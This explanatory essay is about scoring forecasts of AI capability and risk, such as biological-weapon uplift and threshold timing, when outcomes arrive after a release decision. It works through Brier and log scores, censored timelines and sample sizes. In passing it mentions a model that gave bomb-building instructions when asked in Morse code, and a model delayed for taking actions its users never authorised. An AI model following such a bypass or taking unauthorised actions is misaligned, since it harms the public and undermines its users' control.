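# Judging Forecasters of AI Capability and Risk When Outcomes Arrive After the Release Decision

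## Release decisions and the outcomes that come after them

A release decision is the choice to release, restrict, delay or withhold an AI model. Whoever makes that choice relies on forecasts of what the model can do and what harm it may cause, and so has to judge how far to trust the forecasters and their methods. Checking forecasts against outcomes, the obvious way to judge a forecaster, usually comes too late for AI models because most of the outcomes that would test the forecasts arrive after the decision, and some never arrive.

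Suppose a company has finished training a model and has three weeks to decide whether to release it. Its managers ask two forecasters how likely it is that somebody will use the model within five years in a biological attack that kills more than a thousand people. Both forecasters have read the same test results. A specialist in biological weapons answers 3%, and a winner of forecasting tournaments on elections and wars answers 0.1%. The managers would release the model at 0.1%, but at 3% they would hold it back until they had better protections. Even waiting five years would probably not settle who was right, because there will most likely be no attack, an outcome to which the specialist gave a 97% chance and the tournament winner 99.9%.

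Those numbers are illustrative, but forecasters have had a similar disagreement in practice. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts from biorisk experts with forecasts from superforecasters, whom researchers selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions due to resolve within a year. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, a genetically engineered pandemic kills more than 1% of the population within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 10.25%, and about nine in ten superforecasters gave a lower one. Unless such a pandemic happens sooner, the question will stay open for another 74 years.

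### What the decision rests on

In most cases, the company that trained a model decides whether to release it. Governments may get a larger say. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to let regulators block a release if they find its risks unacceptable.

Companies and regulators mostly work with thresholds. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda, describes how assessors estimate the severity and likelihood of a harm, then check whether the risk crosses a line that calls for action. A capability threshold is a line of this kind, defined by what a model can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance to novice actors" (help they could not have got otherwise) that enables them to create known biological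 threats. Crossing a threshold typically obliges the company to add safeguards that make harm less likely, such as a filter on dangerous requests or a limit on who gets access. Much of the evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that evaluators use to score successive models.

Four sorts of forecast feed into all this. One concerns timing: when will some model cross a given threshold? (The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies for estimates of this kind.) Another concerns uplift, the amount by which a model improves an attacker's performance over what search engines and other existing tools allow. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio,

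$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}},$$

so that $U = 1$ means the model adds nothing and $U = 5$ means people do five times as well with it. If people without the model score zero and people with it do not, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given someone an ability they wholly lacked. Companies also need to know how often a model will fail in ordinary use, for instance by taking actions its user never authorised. And behind these lies the probability of a catastrophe, on which opinion is widely scattered. On the chance that humans lose control of AI systems within the next several years, Song and colleagues quote a finding that some experts consider it implausible and others consider it likely.

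Researchers disagree about how directly such evidence governs a release. Vaccaro and colleagues write that uplift experiments can steer deployment decisions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that uplift studies do not currently feed a "go/no-go" choice that needs a single unambiguous answer, and that researchers should use them to learn how people's behaviour changes. That may be a fair description of biology studies in 2025, but it does not apply to release decisions in general, some of which plainly are go or no-go.

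A forecast is only worth checking later if it answers a well-made question, which consists of an event, a deadline and a set of rules for deciding whether the event happened. A probability forecast states how likely the event is as a number between 0 and 100%. The question resolves when somebody applies the rules to settle the outcome, and the horizon is the time between making the forecast and learning that outcome. "Will this model score above 80% on this benchmark by 1 March?" can resolve, but "Is this model dangerous?" can't, because it has no deadline or rules for deciding the answer.

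Resolution rules need careful wording even when the data are in. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them on biology tasks done at a computer. But the confidence interval given with that figure (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, and the adjusted accuracies rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. So the 4.16 seems to be a ratio of odds, and $U$ as Vaccaro and colleagues define it would be smaller. A question that said only "more than four times better" could resolve either way on the same experiment, depending on whether it was judged by odds or by accuracy.

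### Who makes the forecasts

A forecaster is any source of probabilities about the future, and it need not be a person.

Company staff know the model best because they see test results that outsiders do not. Their careers and shares also depend on releases, but this does not always lead them to favour release. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led the company to hold back a model in September 2026. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

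Domain experts, such as virologists or machine-learning researchers, understand the mechanisms, but that does not make them good at numerical forecasting. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier. In the 2023 survey, the median for the full automation of labour, which might seem much the same milestone, was 2116.

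Superforecasters, by contrast, are practised at turning scattered evidence into probabilities. They commonly start from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. There are plenty of past releases from which to calculate one for a question such as "will outsiders find a serious flaw in this model within three months?", but there are no comparable cases for an AI catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which kind of expertise matters more for predicting AI that can do most human work, and that there is no empirical basis for weighting one against the other.

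Trend extrapolations replace judgement with a fitted curve, though forecasters still use some judgement in choosing the curve. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. Sarma and colleagues calculate that agents could handle week-long projects by the late 2020s if the long-run pace continues, or perhaps by late 2026 or early 2027 if they extrapolate only from the recent part of the same data.

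AI systems can forecast too. A language model given a question and some news articles will return a probability in seconds, for thousands of questions if need be. (Language models have also begun to write about forecasting. Three of them drafted most of the text of Sarma and colleagues' review, which the human researchers directed, checked and revised, and that is a reason to treat it as a guide to the literature more than as independent evidence.)

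### Four classes of outcome

What anyone can learn about these forecasters before a release decision depends on whether and when the outcomes of their forecasts become known. These outcomes fall into four classes.

Some outcomes are *known before the decision*. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. They compared it with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and worse on every other benchmark. A company can run tests like these before it decides whether to release a model, so a forecast of the scores can be checked before that decision.

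Other outcomes are *known after the decision*. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. Anyone who had put a probability on such a discovery could then have been scored, too late to inform that release but in time for the next.

Other outcomes are *never known in practice*, such as how much a given model would help a real attacker build a biological weapon. Testing this directly would mean giving the model to half of a group of would-be attackers and comparing the results, which nobody will do. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend safe stand-ins, such as designing a way to make a harmless protein instead of planning how to acquire dangerous material, but they concede that performance on a stand-in does not always predict performance on the real task. An actual attack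 would not settle the question either, because investigators could not replay it without the model.

The last category is outcomes *altered by the decision itself*. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. If a forecaster had warned that this version would take unauthorised actions for customers within a month of release, the delay would prevent anyone from finding out whether the forecast was right. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues more generally that the size of the risk depends on what developers do, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with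 a fixed probability of disaster.

Each question is classed separately, so a single danger can raise questions in all four classes. Worry about biological weapons, for example, raises questions about benchmark scores, flaws that users will find, help to real attackers, and attacks that a safeguard may prevent, one kind for each class. A forecaster may predict the benchmark scores well and still be a poor guide to the attacks.

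### Why waiting seldom helps

A company could in principle delay its release decision until it knew more of the outcomes. But large studies with human participants take months to plan, run and analyse, while models advance from week to week, as Vaccaro and colleagues put it. If companies insisted on a full uplift study at every stage, their evaluations could stall.

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's tests, in May 2025 and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. By 20 February 2026, Sarma and colleagues were quoting scores for Opus 4.6. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* appeared that same month, but the models its novices had used included Opus 4, according to a table of human studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological,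 radiological and nuclear). Another trial from February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used models from mid-2025, as its title indicates.

Decision-makers can still learn something from old results, but those results may understate what newer models can do. On a virus-reconstruction task, Vaccaro and colleagues list uplift ratios of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5.

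Smaller studies are faster but less precise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists laboratory trials with eight and ten participants, and marks the ten-person trial as too small to detect the effect reliably. Repeated measurements also differ. For the task of drafting a plan to acquire biological weapons, Vaccaro and colleagues' review lists an uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from that model's system card and 1.5 from the next system card. This difference is larger than the one between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 on the virus task.

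Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier human studies, and running new trials only for spot checks or when the forecast crosses a preset threshold. This would be quick, but there is currently very little data to fit the regression to, since their review of published studies contains nine uplift ratios across four tasks.

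Competition shortens the time further. Mathur writes that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. In that setting, Amodei considered it substantial when Anthropic decided in November 2026 to postpone training its next model by six weeks. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" that resulted. Companies can therefore choose to wait, but six weeks is less than the months a large human study takes.

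Some outcomes occur only when customers and other outsiders use a model, so no delay before release would be long enough to observe them. For example, outsiders cannot try Morse code on a model that stays inside the company. Song and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma": early measures against a risk may prove unnecessary, while waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared. They suggest borrowing from drug trials, which start small and controlled and expand in stages. Restricting access in this way allows some outcomes to be seen before the full release. However, early users are likely to be friendlier than later ones, so their experience is only a partial guide to what an attacker would do with the model.

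## How a forecast is scored once the outcome is known

Some outcomes do arrive, from earlier models and from staged releases, and they give a forecaster a track record: a set of scores on questions that have resolved. A scoring rule is the formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Researchers mostly use the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, and $x$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

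$$(p-x)^2.$$

Lower is better. Someone who says 70% gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Some researchers add the squared errors on "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure. The numbers below use the single version.)

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, or log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For an event forecast with probability $p$, the score is $\ln p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Here higher is better and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

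A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. A simpler rule, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to the correct answer, is not proper. Metaculus, a website that hosts forecasting questions, shows why in its *Scores FAQ* with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly says 17% can expect about 0.72 points under this rule, while one who says 5% can expect 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

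The Brier score passes that test. Suppose the true probability is $\theta$. With probability $\theta$ the event happens and the forecaster gets $(1-p)^2$; otherwise they get $p^2$. The expected score is therefore

$$\theta(1-p)^2+(1-\theta)p^2=(p-\theta)^2+\theta(1-\theta).$$

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $p=\theta$. Forecasters don't know $\theta$, but the same algebra holds with their own belief in its place. The expected log score is $\theta\ln p+(1-\theta)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope in $p$ is zero only at $p=\theta$, so the log score is proper too.

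A score can easily stop being proper when it is made more readable. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of how well AI systems and people forecast, and ranks them by a "Brier Index" equal to $(1-\sqrt{\text{mean Brier score}})\times 100\%$. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds state in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index is still proper because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A reader replied that on a single question the index reduces to the absolute error, under which the best report is always 0% or 100%. The reader is right, since a transformation can preserve the order of finished scores and still change which report has the best expected score. Over hundreds of questions the distortion should be tiny.

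### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

An average score mixes several things together. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, split the average of any proper score, counted as a penalty, into

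$$\text{average score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{difficulty}.$$

The difficulty term is the score a forecaster would get by giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened. Miscalibration is how much the forecaster's score would improve if we replaced each stated probability with the share of events that happened among the questions given that probability. Discrimination is how much better those corrected forecasts score than the constant forecast.

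For example, suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, saying 20% on half of them and 60% on the other half. Five of the first 50 events happen, and 25 of the second 50. The average Brier score is 0.18. Since 30 of the 100 events happened, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, which is the difficulty. Both groups of forecasts were ten points too high, which adds $0.1^2=0.01$ to the score. The forecaster also separated a group with a 10% rate from a group with a 50% rate, which subtracts 0.04. The total is 0.21 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.18. The constant forecast of 30% would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the questions apart, so good calibration alone is weak evidence of skill.

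Real forecasts seldom share the same few values, so analysts usually sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the forecasts in each bin with how often the event happened. The result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different calibration charts from the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, when they used nine, ten and eleven bins. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins automatically by merging neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

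Raw average scores from different question sets cannot be compared because the questions differ in difficulty. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities expects a Brier score near 0.25 when those probabilities are near one half, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out. A forecaster who answers 10% on events whose true probability is 2% is wrong by a factor of five, yet expects a score of 0.026, which looks about ten times better. If a company compared its staff's record on routine product failures with an outside panel's record on close elections, the difference in scores would mostly reflect the difficulty of the questions.

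Forecasters are easiest to compare fairly when they all answer the same questions. When that is impossible, *An IRT forecasting model* proposes using a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together, from all the answers. ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty, and its comparison of superforecasters with AI systems depends heavily on that adjustment. Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer entirely different ones. The published figures can also change when nobody's accuracy has. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, the superforecasters' adjusted score has stayed the same since July 2024, but their published index fell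 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used for rescaling had changed.

A baseline is useful only if it is hard enough to beat. Metaculus's Baseline score compares forecasters with someone who always says 50%. On a harm that almost never happens, anyone who says 2% scores about 97 out of a possible 100 each time it doesn't happen. The rate of past events or a market price would be a more demanding baseline. *The copier line* calculates that a participant who resubmitted the market price they were shown would score 70.93 on the Brier Index, 4.67 points below superforecasters.

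Other forecasters can serve as the baseline too, provided that the comparison uses subtraction. Metaculus's Peer score is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of the others on the same question. The forecaster can't influence the amount subtracted, so reporting their true probability still gives them the best expected score. Dividing by the average forecast can instead reward misreporting. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examines a score that earthquake researchers had used, based on a forecaster's probability divided by the average probability in the contest. When the true chance is 0.1% and the reference forecast is 0.4%, a forecast of zero earns the highest expected reward.

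### Rare harms

The Brier and log scores usually rank forecasters the same way on questions with middling probabilities, but they can differ greatly on rare harms, such as when one forecaster gave an event 0.1% and another gave it 1%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.9 | −0.001 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | −4.6 | −0.010 |

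If the event happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is worse by only 0.018, even though their probability was ten times lower. Saying 48% instead of 50% about an event that then happens worsens the score by about the same amount. The log scores differ by 2.3, which is $\ln 10$, as they always do when one forecaster gave the actual outcome ten times the probability the other did.

The expected Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the forecast $p$ and the true probability $\theta$, and exceeds its minimum by $(p-\theta)^2$. A forecast of zero therefore exceeds the minimum by $\theta^2$, and any forecast above $2\theta$ does worse. Serafini and colleagues give the example of a true probability of 0.1%, comparable to one estimated near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before its earthquake. On average, a forecaster who ruled out an earthquake would get a better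 Brier score than one who said 0.3%.

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event that happens one time in ten. On average, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 25%, although the first gives the event no chance of happening and the second is merely too high. He concludes that meteorologists should stop using the score. That goes too far, since the true probability still gets the best expected Brier score, and for many uses an error of a few percentage points matters equally at any probability. But his objection does apply to risk forecasts, because nobody knows the true probability of a rare harm, and in practice a company will be choosing between forecasters who are all wrong by some amount.

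The direction of an error also matters, but *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that overestimates and underestimates of the same size get the same expected Brier score. If the true risk is 0.2%, forecasts of 0% and 0.4% have the same expected score, even though the first might lead a company to release a dangerous model and the second might at worst delay a safe one. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may suit systems that raise an alarm when a probability crosses a threshold, because overconfidence in those systems can lead to deaths. Release decisions based on risk thresholds work in much the same way.

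Under the log score, a forecaster who says 0% about something that happens gets minus infinity, and no later success can repair their average. Organisers often prevent this by limiting how bad a score can get, but that can reward forecasters for misreporting very small risks. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, proves that the log score is no longer proper if it treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.05% should then say zero, because zero scores the same as 0.05% if the harm occurs and slightly better if it doesn't. Metaculus instead limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so forecasters can't distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

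The log score is therefore the better choice for judging risk forecasters, with the lowest permitted forecast set well below any probability that would change the decision. But it can't penalize forecasts for being too low unless some harms occur. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 100 independent harms, there is a 37% chance that none happens, in which case a rival who gave each harm 0.1% scores better under both rules.

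### Dates that are still open

Many questions about AI are about when something will happen, such as when a model will cross a capability threshold or when someone will first use a model in a serious attack. The forecaster answers with a curve $F(t)$, the probability that the event has happened by time $t$. If the event has not happened by the date of checking, $\tau$, the question is still open, but the forecast can be scored on what has been observed so far. The forecaster gave a probability of $1-F(\tau)$ to the event not happening by then, and the logarithm of that probability is the score to date.

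Suppose two forecasters gave an event a 20% and a 2% chance of happening within five years, and it does not happen. They gave that outcome probabilities of 0.80 and 0.98. The ratio, $0.98/0.80=1.225$, is a Bayes factor, meaning that the outcome is 1.225 times as probable if the second forecaster is right as it is if the first is. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now put the probability that the second is right at about 55%.

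The evidence builds up year by year. If each forecaster spread the risk evenly, the first gave about 4.4% to each year and the second 0.4%. Every quiet year then multiplies the odds in favour of the second forecaster by about 1.04, and five such years give the 1.225. Log scores add where probabilities multiply, so the difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them. (*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) makes the underlying point that, for independent events, the log score simply measures how probable a forecaster said all the outcomes were.)

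A quiet period is much weaker evidence than an event. If the event had happened within the five years, the factor would have been $0.20/0.02=10$ in favour of the first forecaster, and it would take about eleven quiet periods to cancel that. The specialist and the tournament winner gave lower risks for a biological attack, 3% and 0.1% over five years, so a quiet period favours the tournament winner by a factor of only 1.03. A reader who had trusted the two equally would then place 50.7% of their trust in the tournament winner.

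Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, give the general theory for scoring forecasts of when events will happen if some have not happened by the time of scoring. Their main applications are first-passage times, when a quantity first crosses a threshold, such as a river reaching flood level. They warn against scoring only the events that have already happened. In a simulation of 10,000 products that eventually fail, they checked the forecasts after four months, when about 21% had failed. Scored on those failures alone, the best forecaster received a worse average penalty (0.315) than one who had the same information but systematically predicted failures too early (0.237). Scoring AI timelines only on the milestones that models have reached will favour forecasters with short timelines in the same way.

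The remedy is to keep every question in the sample and cut off every forecast at $\tau$. If the event happened at time $t$ before $\tau$, the log score uses the density the forecaster gave to that time (roughly, the probability per day or per year), and otherwise it uses $1-F(\tau)$. The Brier score has a counterpart,

$$\int_0^\tau \bigl(x(s)-F(s)\bigr)^2\,ds,$$

where $x(s)$ is 1 if the event has happened by time $s$ and 0 if it has not. This treats every date up to $\tau$ as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the Brier scores. Applied to the simulation with a cut-off of six months, it put the best forecaster back in front, at 0.232 against 0.275. The method also works for events that may never happen, since $F$ can level off below 1.

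Even very incomplete records can be informative under this scheme. Taggart and colleagues compared two flood-forecasting systems at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology over 665 occasions. On more than 81% of them, the river did not even reach the minor-flood level within the seven-day forecast period, but one system was still detectably better.

However, these scores cover only the part of the forecast before $\tau$. In the same simulation, a well-informed forecaster who predicted failures too late beat a less informed but well-calibrated one when the cut-off was six months, but lost when it was twelve. Two people who agree about AI until 2027 but disagree about the 2030s will have identical scores in 2027. Taggart and colleagues also prove that no scoring method of this kind works for an average date, because the average depends on probabilities beyond the cut-off. Medians and other percentiles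 can be scored. A company that wants to check timeline forecasts early should therefore ask for a median or a full curve rather than an "expected date".

Whoever scores the forecasts should fix the checking dates in advance. Metaculus gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve early only as a yes. If the site averaged scores only over the days until resolution, forecasters could gain by saying nearly 100% at first and lowering it later, because the early days would weigh most when the answer was yes. Metaculus instead gives each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date a score of zero, so that every day has the same weight whatever happens.

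### Waiting for late information

In many tournaments, people can enter a question late and revise their forecasts as often as they like. A plain Brier average covers only the days on which a person had a forecast standing, so it rewards waiting. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. One forecaster says 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest, while a second joins on day 51 and says 90%. The second gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.085, even though their forecasts were identical from day 51 on and only the first forecaster had given a forecast that could inform a decision on day 20.

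The usual fix is to score every day and fill in missing forecasts with the group's average score for that day. If the group scored 0.16 over the first fifty days, the latecomer also ends up with 0.085. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that forecasters can still gain by waiting, because the group usually improves as news comes in and those who wait benefit from its better scores. For yes-or-no questions, they would fill the gaps with the score of a 50% forecast. They also propose giving later days more weight, because they consider late errors less excusable. On data from 9,694 forecasters in a four-year geopolitical tournament, superforecasters scored better under a version whose weights rise steadily with time than under the other rules.

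That weighting may be reasonable for identifying talent, but it fits release decisions poorly, because a company has to act on the forecast it has when it decides. The company would do better to choose a date, such as three weeks before each release, and score the forecast in place on that date. Metaculus calls this a spot score.

### Prizes for the winner

Proper scoring rules encourage honesty when forecasters care about their expected score, but a contest with one prize gives them a reason to care about winning instead. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports more than 90% instead, she wins if the event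 happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

Contestants do act on such reasoning. The winner of a 2017 basketball-prediction contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. When a harm is rare, forecasters who reason this way are tempted to report a probability closer to zero than they believe. If ten forecasters correctly believe that a harm has a 1% chance, and nine of them report 1%, the one who reports 0% will beat the others 99% of the time. The title of superforecaster went to the top 2% of a tournament ranking, although this tactic is less effective in a ranking over many questions than on a single event.

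Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest which picks its winner by a fixed rule, without any element of chance, can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery. With $n$ forecasters, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(1+R_i-\bar R_{-i}\bigr),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score and $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average of the same quantity for the others. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning by her own reckoning if she says so, and 49.4% if she claims 95%. Honesty pays, but the lottery barely separates the two forecasters. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1.

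This second design guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the events are independent. Questions about AI often break that condition, since one unexpectedly strong model can settle a dozen benchmark questions at once. Organisers like single prizes because they attract publicity and are cheap to administer, but neither advantage matters much to a company with a panel of ten. It can pay every forecaster according to a proper score, and should be careful about promising next year's contract to whoever comes first, since that is also a single prize.

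## How many resolved forecasts separate skill from luck

A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event can still get a worse score than one who doesn't, because the outcomes may happen to favor the other's forecasts. A company comparing two track records therefore needs to know how likely the better score is to belong to the better forecaster. That likelihood depends first on how many questions have resolved.

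### Two forecasters ten points apart

Suppose a series of independent events each have a 70% chance of happening. Forecaster A always says 70%, which is exactly right, and forecaster B always says 60%. When an event happens, A's Brier score is 0.09 and B's is 0.16, so A gains 0.07 on B. When it doesn't, A gets 0.49 and B gets 0.36, so A loses 0.13. A's average gain per question is

$$0.7\times 0.07-0.3\times 0.13=0.01.$$

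Each question moves the comparison by either +0.07 or −0.13, so the standard deviation per question (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is $0.20\times\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3}\approx 0.092$, about nine times the average gain.

Over $n$ questions the noise in the average shrinks to $0.092/\sqrt n$. Researchers commonly want at most a 5% chance of declaring A better when the two are equally good, and at least an 80% chance of noticing when A really is better (this second figure is called the power of the test). To satisfy both, the true gain has to be about 2.487 times the noise in the average, so

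$$n=\left(\frac{2.487\times 0.0917}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 520.$$

Switching to the log score doesn't help, since the same calculation then gives about 540.

A company that has to hire one of the two can settle for less evidence. A will be ahead whenever more than 65% of the events happen. After 50 questions, B will be ahead about 22% of the time, so hiring the leader would get the company the better forecaster about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That helps with hiring, but it is weak support for a decision that depends on whether a risk is 60% or 70%.

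The figure of 520 also applies only if A and B answer the same questions, because much of the luck is then common to both and cancels out. If they answered separate sets of questions, each would need about 2,600, even if all the questions were equally difficult.

Larger differences in skill are much easier to detect. If A is exactly right and B is off by $d$, A's average gain is $d^2$, while the noise grows only in proportion to $d$. For events with a 70% chance, the number of questions needed is about $5.2/d^2$. Distinguishing A from a forecaster who says 40% takes 58 questions, compared with 130 for one who says 50% and more than 2,000 for one who says 65%.

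Real forecasters' errors vary from question to question. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation in which a perfect forecaster competed against opponents with random errors, on questions whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. An opponent who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question tournaments, and one with twice as much noise won about 8%. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant in fewer than half of the runs.

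A reader of Metaculus' post replied that this might only mean the simulated differences were small, since average scores among the top 20 in a recent Metaculus cup differed by about 0.05, roughly the largest difference simulated. But tournament scores reflect luck as well as skill, so their spread overstates the differences in skill between forecasters.

### The rule of about 100 questions

People who run geopolitical tournaments usually give a lower figure than 520. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* puts the number needed to tell consistent accuracy from lucky guesses at around 100. Its writer took part in the Good Judgment Project, the research team that first selected superforecasters, where participants took nine months to build up such a record. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) likewise advises organisers with enough resources to start with thousands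 of forecasters, pose 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%.

The two figures are compatible because tournament organisers look for exceptional people in a mixed crowd, and those people score much better than average. We can check this against results from the project. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Over 136 questions, the average Brier score was 0.173 for the market of superforecasters and 0.215 for the market of other participants, on the scale that doubles every figure. The reported standard error of 0.014 implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 per question, so by the formula above, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 90 questions.

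A hundred resolved forecasts is a reasonable number for telling an elite crowd from an ordinary one. It is too low for choosing between two elite forecasters, because their skill differs less and an individual's forecasts are noisier than a crowd's. A company that has already narrowed its choice to a few good forecasters therefore needs more than 100.

### Questions that share a driver

All these numbers hold only if the questions are independent. Questions about AI rarely are, because many depend on the pace of progress. If one strong model resolves twenty benchmark questions in favour of forecasters who expected rapid progress, their twenty correct answers are closer to one success than to twenty.

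The standard way to allow for this is to convert the questions into an equivalent number of independent ones, called the effective sample size. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the score differences on any two questions, so that 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. Then $n$ questions are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The denominator is the factor by which the shared driver increases the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the average score difference.

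| Questions resolved | Worth at ρ = 0.02 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 22 | 8 |
| 100 | 34 | 9 |
| 520 | 46 | 10 |

The first row uses the number of questions resolved so far in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest between experts and superforecasters. As $n$ grows, the questions' worth approaches but never exceeds $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.1 no number of questions is worth more than 10 independent ones. A and B would be distinguishable by the standard above only if the correlation were below 0.002.

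To see why more questions stop helping, suppose that 85% of the events happen in years of rapid progress and only 55% in slow years. A thousand questions asked in a slow year will give a precise estimate of the 55% rate, so B, who said 60%, will look better than A. With a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes, A would score better than B only about two times in three, even with thousands of questions.

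The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, and the real figure depends on which questions are asked and how the forecasters disagree. It is the correlation across questions in the difference between the two forecasters' scores, which can be low even when the events are closely related. If one forecaster gives the higher probability on half of the questions and the lower probability on the other half, unexpectedly fast or slow progress helps them on some questions and hurts them on others. Correlation adds most to the number of forecasts needed when one forecaster consistently expects faster progress than the other, which is also the disagreement that a company deciding about safeguards would most like to settle.

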